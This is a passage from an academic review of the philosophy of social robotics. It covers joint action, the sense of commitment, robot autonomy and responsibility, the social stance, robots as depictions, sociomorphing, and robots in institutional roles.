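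Two people reduce these uncertainties by relying on extensive shared background knowledge and habits. They follow each other's gaze, nod, and exaggerate movements to make them easier to interpret. In one experiment that Clodic and colleagues cite, partners who could see where each other was looking divided up a visual search and were much more efficient than people searching alone. By contrast, people often misjudge what a robot can perceive.

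Clodic and colleagues therefore want the robot to keep separate models of itself and of the human, and to work out what each can see. It must also interpret what it perceives in terms that the human shares, recognising, for example, that the human is handing it a block and not just that something moved. Its own movements must let the human tell what it is about to do. These requirements are very different from Lindner and Eschenbach's regions. Clodic and colleagues put "mental" in quotation marks when they write of the robot's models, but a robot that tracks what its partner sees, knows and intends does what a mindreader does.

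When a human building a tower with a robot drops a block on the robot's side of the table, the robot can respond in two ways. It can adjust to its partner by pushing the block back within reach so that the human can finish the move, which Clodic and colleagues call *dyadic* adjustment. Or it can adjust to their shared goal by putting the block on the tower itself. This is *triadic* adjustment, since it involves the two partners and their goal. According to research by Tomasello and colleagues, infants begin to share goals with a partner at around 9 to 12 months and start coordinating roles at around 12 to 15 months, for example by placing blocks while an adult steadies the tower.

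Putting the block on the stack isn't always the more cooperative thing to do. If the human is a stroke patient practising her grip, the robot should give the block back, because their goal is her recovery and the tower is only the exercise. A robot that represented the goal as "four blocks and a pyramid" would wrongly stack the block for her. The framework can accommodate this case, but whether the robot chooses the right action depends on how it learns what the joint goal is. Clodic and colleagues leave that out of their scenario, in which the human might simply set the task with a command.

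Clodic and colleagues also leave open whether the robot has to be committed to the task. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains a shared intention by the way partners adjust their plans to each other, which a robot might be able to do. For Margaret Gilbert, people share an intention only if they are jointly committed, which gives each of them obligations and a right to the other's contribution. Clodic and colleagues treat the variety of theories as a sign that shared intentions take several forms. This view suits an engineer, but if Gilbert is right, a robot that can't have obligations doesn't share an intention, even if it does the task well. They ask, but don't answer, how a robot could express its readiness to commit itself and how the partners would know when the commitment had ended. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) returned to the subject in *Commitments in Human-Robot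 Interaction*.

### Feeling committed to a machine

Alessandro Salice and John Michael focus on commitment in *Joint Commitments and Group Identification in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). They first explain what commitments do for people. A commitment is a binding undertaking to another agent, who is entitled to rely on it. It keeps people motivated when their wishes change, which makes others willing to depend on them. For example, someone will lift one end of a heavy table only if she expects someone else to lift the other. The chapter then discusses five problems roboticists could face in trying to implement commitments and argues for some possible solutions.

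*The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice 2016), a companion article, sets out the most general difficulty as the "But robots can't commit!" objection. A commitment is supposed to hold even when something more tempting comes along. But a robot always takes the option that its program ranks highest, so it seems unable to resist temptation. If its programmers make it rank keeping its word highest, one may doubt that it acts because of the commitment rather than just the program.

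Michael and Salice avoid the objection by separating commitment from the *sense* of commitment. Strictly, a commitment exists when one person has assured another that she will do something, the other has acknowledged this, and both know it. The sense of commitment can arise without any assurance. Polly and Pam, two factory workers, always smoke together on the balcony in their coffee break, and one day Polly doesn't come. She never promised to, but after two or three years of shared breaks she will probably feel that she owes Pam an explanation. After two or three weeks she would feel this only slightly. The feeling will also be stronger if Pam relies on Polly's lighter or has to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony.

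Polly has a sense of being committed to the extent that believing Pam expects her to come motivates her to do so. Pam has a sense that Polly is committed to the extent that Pam expects her to come because Pam's own goal depends on it. Brandl and Esken also describe three-year-olds as following rules because others expect it, so people could have this relation to a robot without either side understanding norms in the full sense.

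People sometimes feel a sense of commitment even where they would deny that any commitment exists. For example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying, his dog bounds over, and Sam feels that he ought to play fetch. Frank gets angry with his phone when the battery dies before he has looked up the address of a party, as if it had betrayed him. Michael and Salice ask roboticists to build machines that people treat in this way. The sense of commitment can take four forms. The human may feel committed to the robot or feel that the robot is committed to her, and the robot may have functional counterparts of both attitudes.

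Michael and Salice suggest six ways to produce a sense of commitment: a reputation for helping, expressions of emotion, eye contact, movements that are easy to read, closely coordinated work and mutual support. Much of their evidence comes from interactions between people. In one study, four-year-olds could take a small prize alone or try for a better one that required a partner, and they were far more likely to try for the better one after eye contact. It is a guess that a robot's eyes would have the same effect. For mutual support, Michael and Salice cite an actual robot, a museum guide called Rackham built by Clodic and colleagues, which made agreements with visitors, checked that they were following and adjusted its pace to theirs. Rackham shows that a robot can do what a committed guide would do, but not whether the visitors felt any obligation to stay. In his later book *The Philosophy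 and Psychology of Commitment*, Michael writes that how people judge the strength of commitments is not well understood, even when only people are involved.

This is compatible with Seibt's claim that a commitment either exists or doesn't, and that nobody can make a pretended or slightly binding one. Michael and Salice say that the feeling of obligation comes in degrees, and Polly can feel slightly obliged whether or not she is obliged. Sam isn't pretending when he throws the ball. He acts as a committed person would, and from a similar motive, which is consistent with Seibt's argument.

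Michael and Salice imagine a patient who takes her pills regularly because she has made a commitment to her robot nurse. On the strict definition, the nurse would have to acknowledge her assurance. If it can't, she has made no commitment and only feels that she has, so the robot's influence depends on a mistaken belief and may stop when she notices the mistake. If it can, the commitment is real, and the robot is entitled to complain when she skips a dose. Seibt's argument rules out anything in between. Michael and Salice leave open whether robots can really engage in commitments, which is reasonable in an article on design, but a hospital would not know which of the two kinds of robot it was installing.

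The opposite mistake could be dangerous. Michael and Salice hope that people who sense a robot's commitment will be more willing to rely on it in rescue operations and operating theatres. But if a rescuer goes under a beam because the robot holding it made eye contact with her, her safety depends on the robot's strength and reliability, and eye contact isn't evidence of either. Designers would have to make sure that robots give such signals only when they can do their part.

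The last part of *Joint Commitments and Group Identification in Human-Robot Interaction* deals with commitments that several agents hold together towards a shared goal. Because these commitments involve a group, Salice and Michael ask what it would take for people to identify with a group that includes a robot. Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) brought concepts from the social psychology of groups into human-robot interaction research in *I–C–E Framework*, and noted that the field had mostly studied one person with one robot.

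A person could probably identify with such a group even if the robot identified with nothing, just as a sailor can think of the crew and the ship as "us". A joint commitment in Gilbert's sense requires more, because each member has to express readiness to be bound together with the others. A warehouse worker may therefore be proud of a team that includes three robots and work harder for it, but if one of the robots stops mid-shift, she can complain only to her human colleagues or to the company that supplied the robot.

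## Hakli's own answer and the debate on robot sociality since 2017

### Why robots cannot owe anything

On Hakli's view, the warehouse worker has no complaint against the robot because it never had an obligation to stay. In 2014 Hakli had described the mismatch between philosophers' demands and everyday talk about robots, but he had not resolved it. He gave an answer in 2020 at *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions*, a symposium that Pacherie convened at the Collective Intentionality Conference. He argued that robots are not autonomous in the sense that matters for personhood or moral responsibility. Strictly speaking, they therefore have no obligations and cannot make commitments or take part in joint actions. They are also not proper objects of trust, although people can presumably rely on a robot as they rely on a bridge. But engineers can program robots to behave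 just as a cooperative partner would, and people may treat such robots as social agents for practical purposes.

Hakli had already defended the claim about autonomy with Mäkelä, a colleague at Helsinki, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019). They start from the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came by her values. In one of Mele's examples, brainwashers replace an easygoing philosopher's values overnight with those of a hard-working one. The two women now have the same values, but only the hard-working philosopher holds them autonomously. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is in a similar position to the brainwashed woman because it is a product of engineering. They conclude that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy, and that better technology would not change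 this.

The comparison is open to doubt because the brainwashers override values the philosopher already had, whereas a new robot has none to override. People don't choose their genes or their first teachers either, and they become responsible as they learn to revise what others gave them. If a robot revised its goals over many years, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to explain why its origin in a factory still mattered more than everything that had happened since.

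Suppose a diagnostic program misleads a doctor in a way its makers could not have foreseen. Nobody had the control and knowledge that responsibility traditionally requires. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap". Some would fill it by treating the doctor and the program as a hybrid agent whose parts share the blame. Hakli and Mäkelä also reject this compromise, arguing that if the program can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible.

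Hakli says only that robots' lack of autonomy "arguably" rules out joint action. The caution is justified, because toddlers build towers with adults without being morally responsible. The argument works better for commitments, because an agent that nobody can hold to its word has not made a commitment. On this view, the patient who promises her robot nurse to take her pills only feels committed.

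That feeling may still be useful. Pacherie noted at the symposium that people seem much less motivated to work with robots than with each other and find robots harder to predict. Michael suggested that a sense of commitment could make people more patient with a robot that works badly and more willing to teach it. It might also keep them alert when a robot works so smoothly that the job becomes boring.

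### The social stance

The practical half of Hakli's answer needs a test for when it makes sense to treat a robot as a social agent. *What does it take to be a social agent?* (Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic 2020) bases its test on Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict what things will do. Knowing the physical properties of a dry branch is enough to predict that it will snap if someone bends it. Someone who steps into a lift can take the design stance and predict that it will do what lifts are for. A rabbit's behaviour is easiest to predict by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the rabbit as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, it runs because it wants to get away from a walker it thinks is a threat.

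A tired man hurries towards his office and then stands still at a red light. It is simpler to explain this by saying that his job starts at eight and that people have to stop at red lights than by citing his beliefs and desires. Fernández Castro and colleagues call this kind of explanation, which cites norms and roles, the social stance. They apply it to a robot crossing a room towards the exit. Two people are talking in the middle of the room with plenty of space between them, but the robot goes around them. An observer might suppose that it is following the norm against walking between people in conversation. If the robot is consistently easier to explain and predict by citing norms, she is justified in calling it a social agent.

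One detour would not be enough to make the social stance useful. Lindner and Eschenbach's robot could take the same path after computing a region to avoid, and an observer who knew this could predict the path from the robot's design. The stance becomes useful when a robot follows so many norms in so many situations that predicting its actions from its design would be hopeless. This also makes social agency depend on the observer, since a robot's programmer may not need the social stance when a visitor does. Fernández Castro and colleagues can accept this because they treat the stance as a useful way of talking and allow that there may be much more to human sociality. Dennett himself has rejected this reading of the intentional stance.

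They list five requirements for a minimal social agent:

1. **Intentional agency.** Others can make sense of its behaviour as rationally motivated by beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. **Sensitivity to other agents.** It distinguishes agents from objects and behaves differently around them. Unconsciously copying someone's posture is a simple form of this, and mindreading is an advanced one.
3. **A tendency to interact.** It seeks contact and takes an interest in what others do. An animal that merely manipulated others for its own ends would not qualify.
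4. **Understanding of norms.** It recognises when its own or another's behaviour fits a norm, and adjusts its own accordingly.
5. **Evaluation and regulation.** It judges actions by norms and responds to them, for example by blaming, approving or asking for reasons. Anger or a refusal to cooperate can be enough.

Fernández Castro and colleagues leave out consciousness because it need not show in behaviour, and speech because many animals interact socially without it. They also leave out the human capacity for shared intentions because they want the concept to cover social animals.

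A three-year-old who protests when someone breaks a rule seems to meet all five requirements, though on Brandl and Esken's account she has reached only the second of three stages. Brandl and Esken also care about an agent's reasons for following a rule. From the social stance, it matters only that citing the rule helps predict what the agent will do, as it does for a self-driving car at a red light. The car would still fail the fifth requirement unless it also objected when other drivers ran the light.

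This requirement is awkward for designers. A robot that sought company and showed disapproval would probably stir up people's emotions, and Fernández Castro and colleagues hope that engineers can use the list to build socially effective robots that don't. A care home might prefer a robot that knocks before entering and never scolds anybody, even though it would not count as a social agent by this standard.

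None of the requirements requires a body, so they can also apply to a chatbot built on a large language model. It can explain why it is rude to walk between two people who are talking, apologise for a tactless reply and object to an insult. It does less well on the tendency to interact, since it usually waits for someone to write to it. Judged by behaviour alone, such a program is arguably closer to social agency than any robot discussed in the 2017 book. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would still apply to it, because its developers shaped its values in training.

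Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, object that even the intentional stance attributes too much to a machine. They draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that beliefs come only in large, coherent sets. Nobody can intend to pour coffee, for instance, without also believing that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. People who take the intentional stance towards a machine may credit it with such a set of beliefs, and then with moral agency as well. The design stance attributes too little, because some machines choose their means intelligently. Strasser and Wilby therefore propose an "AI-stance", in which people treat a machine as fully rational about means but not rational at all about ends. For example, a navigation system may be better than the driver at working out how to reach the airport, but it can't judge whether the trip is worth making.

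As Strasser and Wilby acknowledge, Dennett takes the intentional stance even towards chess computers and has a separate "personal stance" for moral agents, so their objection is mostly to what people associate with the intentional stance. Fernández Castro and colleagues avoid this objection by explicitly declining to treat robots as persons. Strasser and Wilby also argue that the intentional stance is useless outside the domain for which a machine was designed. This is true of a chess computer but much less true of general-purpose language models. Their distinction between means and ends has held up better, since developers and users still set the overall goals. However, a program working on a long task has to choose many intermediate goals itself.

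Unlike Hakli and Mäkelä, Strasser and Wilby would let a machine bear some moral responsibility within a limited domain. They suggest that researchers consider whether artificial systems could carry liability insurance. Insurance would compensate accident victims without making the machine blameworthy.

### Perceiving a partner or playing along

The stances are used to explain and predict behaviour, but they do not fully explain why anyone would drink a toast with a robot. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe an armless robot called Smooth that served water to three Danes and said "Cheers!" in English. One of the Danes, called Beth in the paper, raised her glass and answered "Cheers". A moment later she turned her head and spoke to her companions in Danish, which would have been very impolite if Smooth had been a person. Clark and Fischer ask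 how people can treat a robot as a partner while knowing it is a machine.

They answer that people interpret the robot as a depiction. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can attend to the marble, to the marble as a carved figure, or to the biblical hero about to fight Goliath. Similarly, Beth can attend to Smooth's machinery, to the machine as a depiction, or to the character who is proposing a toast. She plays along with the character and can stop whenever she likes. Not everyone plays along. In one study, 97 percent of participants responded when a robot greeted them and offered its hand. Smooth got a response from 78 percent of the people it greeted in a concert hall lobby, and a robotic wheelchair from 40 percent.

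These figures count against the older view that people automatically respond to machines socially, but they do not show that the people who responded were pretending. People sometimes ignore a stranger's greeting too, and a talking wheelchair may seem less sociable than a robot that holds out its hand.

Seibt, Vestergaard and Damholdt (2020), in *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing*, had offered an explanation that doesn't rely on pretence. To anthropomorphise a robot is to project imaginary human capacities onto it. To "sociomorph" it is to perceive real but non-human social capacities in it, much as people do with animals when, for example, they notice that a dog wants to play. Seibt and her colleagues shifted the focus from how closely a robot simulates a human to how people experience the robot.

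Replying to Clark and Fischer, Seibt accepted that people sometimes see a robot's action as a depiction. Kismet's poor smile takes effort to interpret, so people understand it as a picture of a smile. But the smile of a more sophisticated robot such as Sophia may strike them as insincere, and a depicted smile can't be insincere in that way. She also noted that robot movements trigger many of the same unconscious perceptual mechanisms as human movements. This is weaker evidence, because depictions can produce strong reactions too. In a study Clark and Fischer cite, about a fifth of the students who watched a funeral scene from *Steel Magnolias* cried, although they knew they were watching actors.

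Seibt's earlier argument against treating robots as fiction was based on commitments, so it does not refute Clark and Fischer's account of a toast that commits Beth to nothing. A rescue robot that orders people out of a building is harder to explain as pretence. Clark and Fischer say that people regard most social robots as representing the authorities responsible for them, as a shop assistant represents a bakery. Seibt replies that a robot can give orders as a representative but not as a fictional character such as Hamlet, since no social interaction can be partly actual and partly fictional. Clark and Fischer could answer that the order really comes from the fire service, as it would with a recorded announcement. But then people obey without pretending anything, and the depiction does not explain why they should obey.

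Clark and Fischer sometimes write that robots *are* depictions and sometimes that people *see* them as depictions. In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that the first claim is philosophical and the second psychological, so they need separate support. Seibt's argument about commitments concerns what people can coherently do with a robot and leaves open what they believe about the robot.

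Datteri (2025) examines what people believe about robots. In the journal article, he distinguishes his question from the one in Seibt's chapter and classes Clark and Fischer's theory as a form of fictionalism. For Datteri, attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it. Suppose John and a child invent a story about NAO, and John says that NAO believes an object is an apple. He believes this only of the NAO in their story, just as people who say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street don't expect to find him there. On this definition, someone who is only playing along attributes no mental states to the robot. Neither does someone who adopts the social stance merely as a tool, because she accepts an assumption to make predictions without believing it.

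Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, tested such beliefs in a pilot study with 66 Swedish-speaking adults. Most (71 percent) said that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, while 24 percent did not know and 5 percent said that robots have them. When asked whether robots could ever have them, 52 percent said no, 30 percent did not know and 18 percent said yes. Few changed their minds after considering 15 claims about thinking, including one about whether it requires a nervous system.

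If these answers are typical, most people who deal with robots resemble the man in Hakli's 2014 puzzle, who attributes no thoughts to the robot but still finds the exchange social. However, the participants answered a questionnaire about robots in general, without meeting one, and nobody asked them whether talking to a robot is a social interaction. Seibt and her colleagues can also accept the result, since the capacities people perceive in sociomorphing need not include thoughts.

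Bisconti and Possati, in *Sociomorphing and an Actor-Network approach to Social Robotics*, welcome the idea of sociomorphing but object that Seibt and her colleagues still measure sociality by its likeness to human sociality. The objection is fair, because each degree of simulation is a degree of similarity to a human process. If a robot could sense a resident's heartbeat from across the room and keep its distance when she was tense, its response would have no close human counterpart.

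Bisconti and Possati also want researchers to look beyond one person with one robot. Two residents of a nursing home may get to know each other by stroking a robot together or talking about what it does. To study such groups, they use actor-network theory, in which researchers treat both people and things as able to change a network of relationships. This is useful for observing the nursing home, but a coffee machine can also bring two residents together. A researcher who wants to know what makes the robot a social partner still needs to explain what it can do that the coffee machine can't.

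### Robots in institutional roles

The Robophilosophy conferences, held every two years, also began to cover larger settings. The 2018 meeting dealt with robots in politics and public space. Hakli edited the proceedings of the 2022 meeting, *Social Robots in Social Institutions*, with Mäkelä and Seibt. They include the papers by Strasser and Wilby and by Bisconti and Possati.

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, asks whether a robot could hold a position such as nurse or police officer. He begins with a theory of joint action that he had developed for people. Two movers lift a piano onto a truck together if they meet these conditions:

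- Each intentionally lifts his end.
- Each lifts if, and only if, he believes that the other is doing his part.
- Each lifts in order to get the piano onto the truck.
- Each correctly believes all this about the other, and they share this knowledge.

Suppose a robot replaces one of the movers. It lifts when its sensors register that the other end is rising, and stops when the piano is on the truck. Miller thinks the robot has neither intentions nor ends, so it and the human perform a joint *task*, which is only analogous to a joint action. He prefers his theory to those that require an irreducible "we-intention", because it is unclear how a robot, or a human and a robot together, could have one. On Miller's account, Clodic and colleagues' robot also performs only a joint task when it stacks blocks with a human, however well it adjusts to its partner.

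Miller sets a higher standard for institutional roles. A police officer's right to arrest people derives partly from the security that the police exist to provide, and moral principles limit how the officer may use it. To fill the role, an officer has to judge whether an end justifies the means, and Miller holds that robots cannot recognise moral properties at all. He also doubts that engineers can find physical properties that reliably accompany moral ones. Language models make this obstacle look smaller, since they can often correctly label an act as cruel or unfair from a description, even though nobody has listed the physical signs of cruelty for them. Miller could still reply that giving the right verdict is different from acting for a moral reason.

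A role also places its holder under someone's authority. A manager who gives an employee an order has a right to be obeyed, and the employee can refuse and be held responsible for refusing. If an operator has only causal control over a robot, the robot is not under authority in this sense and cannot properly hold the role.

Clark and Fischer, by contrast, list receptionists, tutors and caretakers among the representatives for which commercial robots already exist. They illustrate how human employees differ from such robots with a call Clark once made to book a room at a hotel in California. The woman who answered was in South Dakota, near where he had grown up, and she broke off from her duties to chat about the area before returning to them. She could do this because she was a person as well as a receptionist, whereas few robots can make small talk. Miller would say that a robot at the desk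 does a receptionist's tasks but is not a receptionist.

Miller and Hakli agree that today's robots have no obligations, but Miller limits his claims to these robots and those that will soon follow. He would have reason to reconsider if a robot could make moral judgments and choose its own ends. Hakli and Mäkelä would still deny that such a robot was responsible, because engineers had made it.
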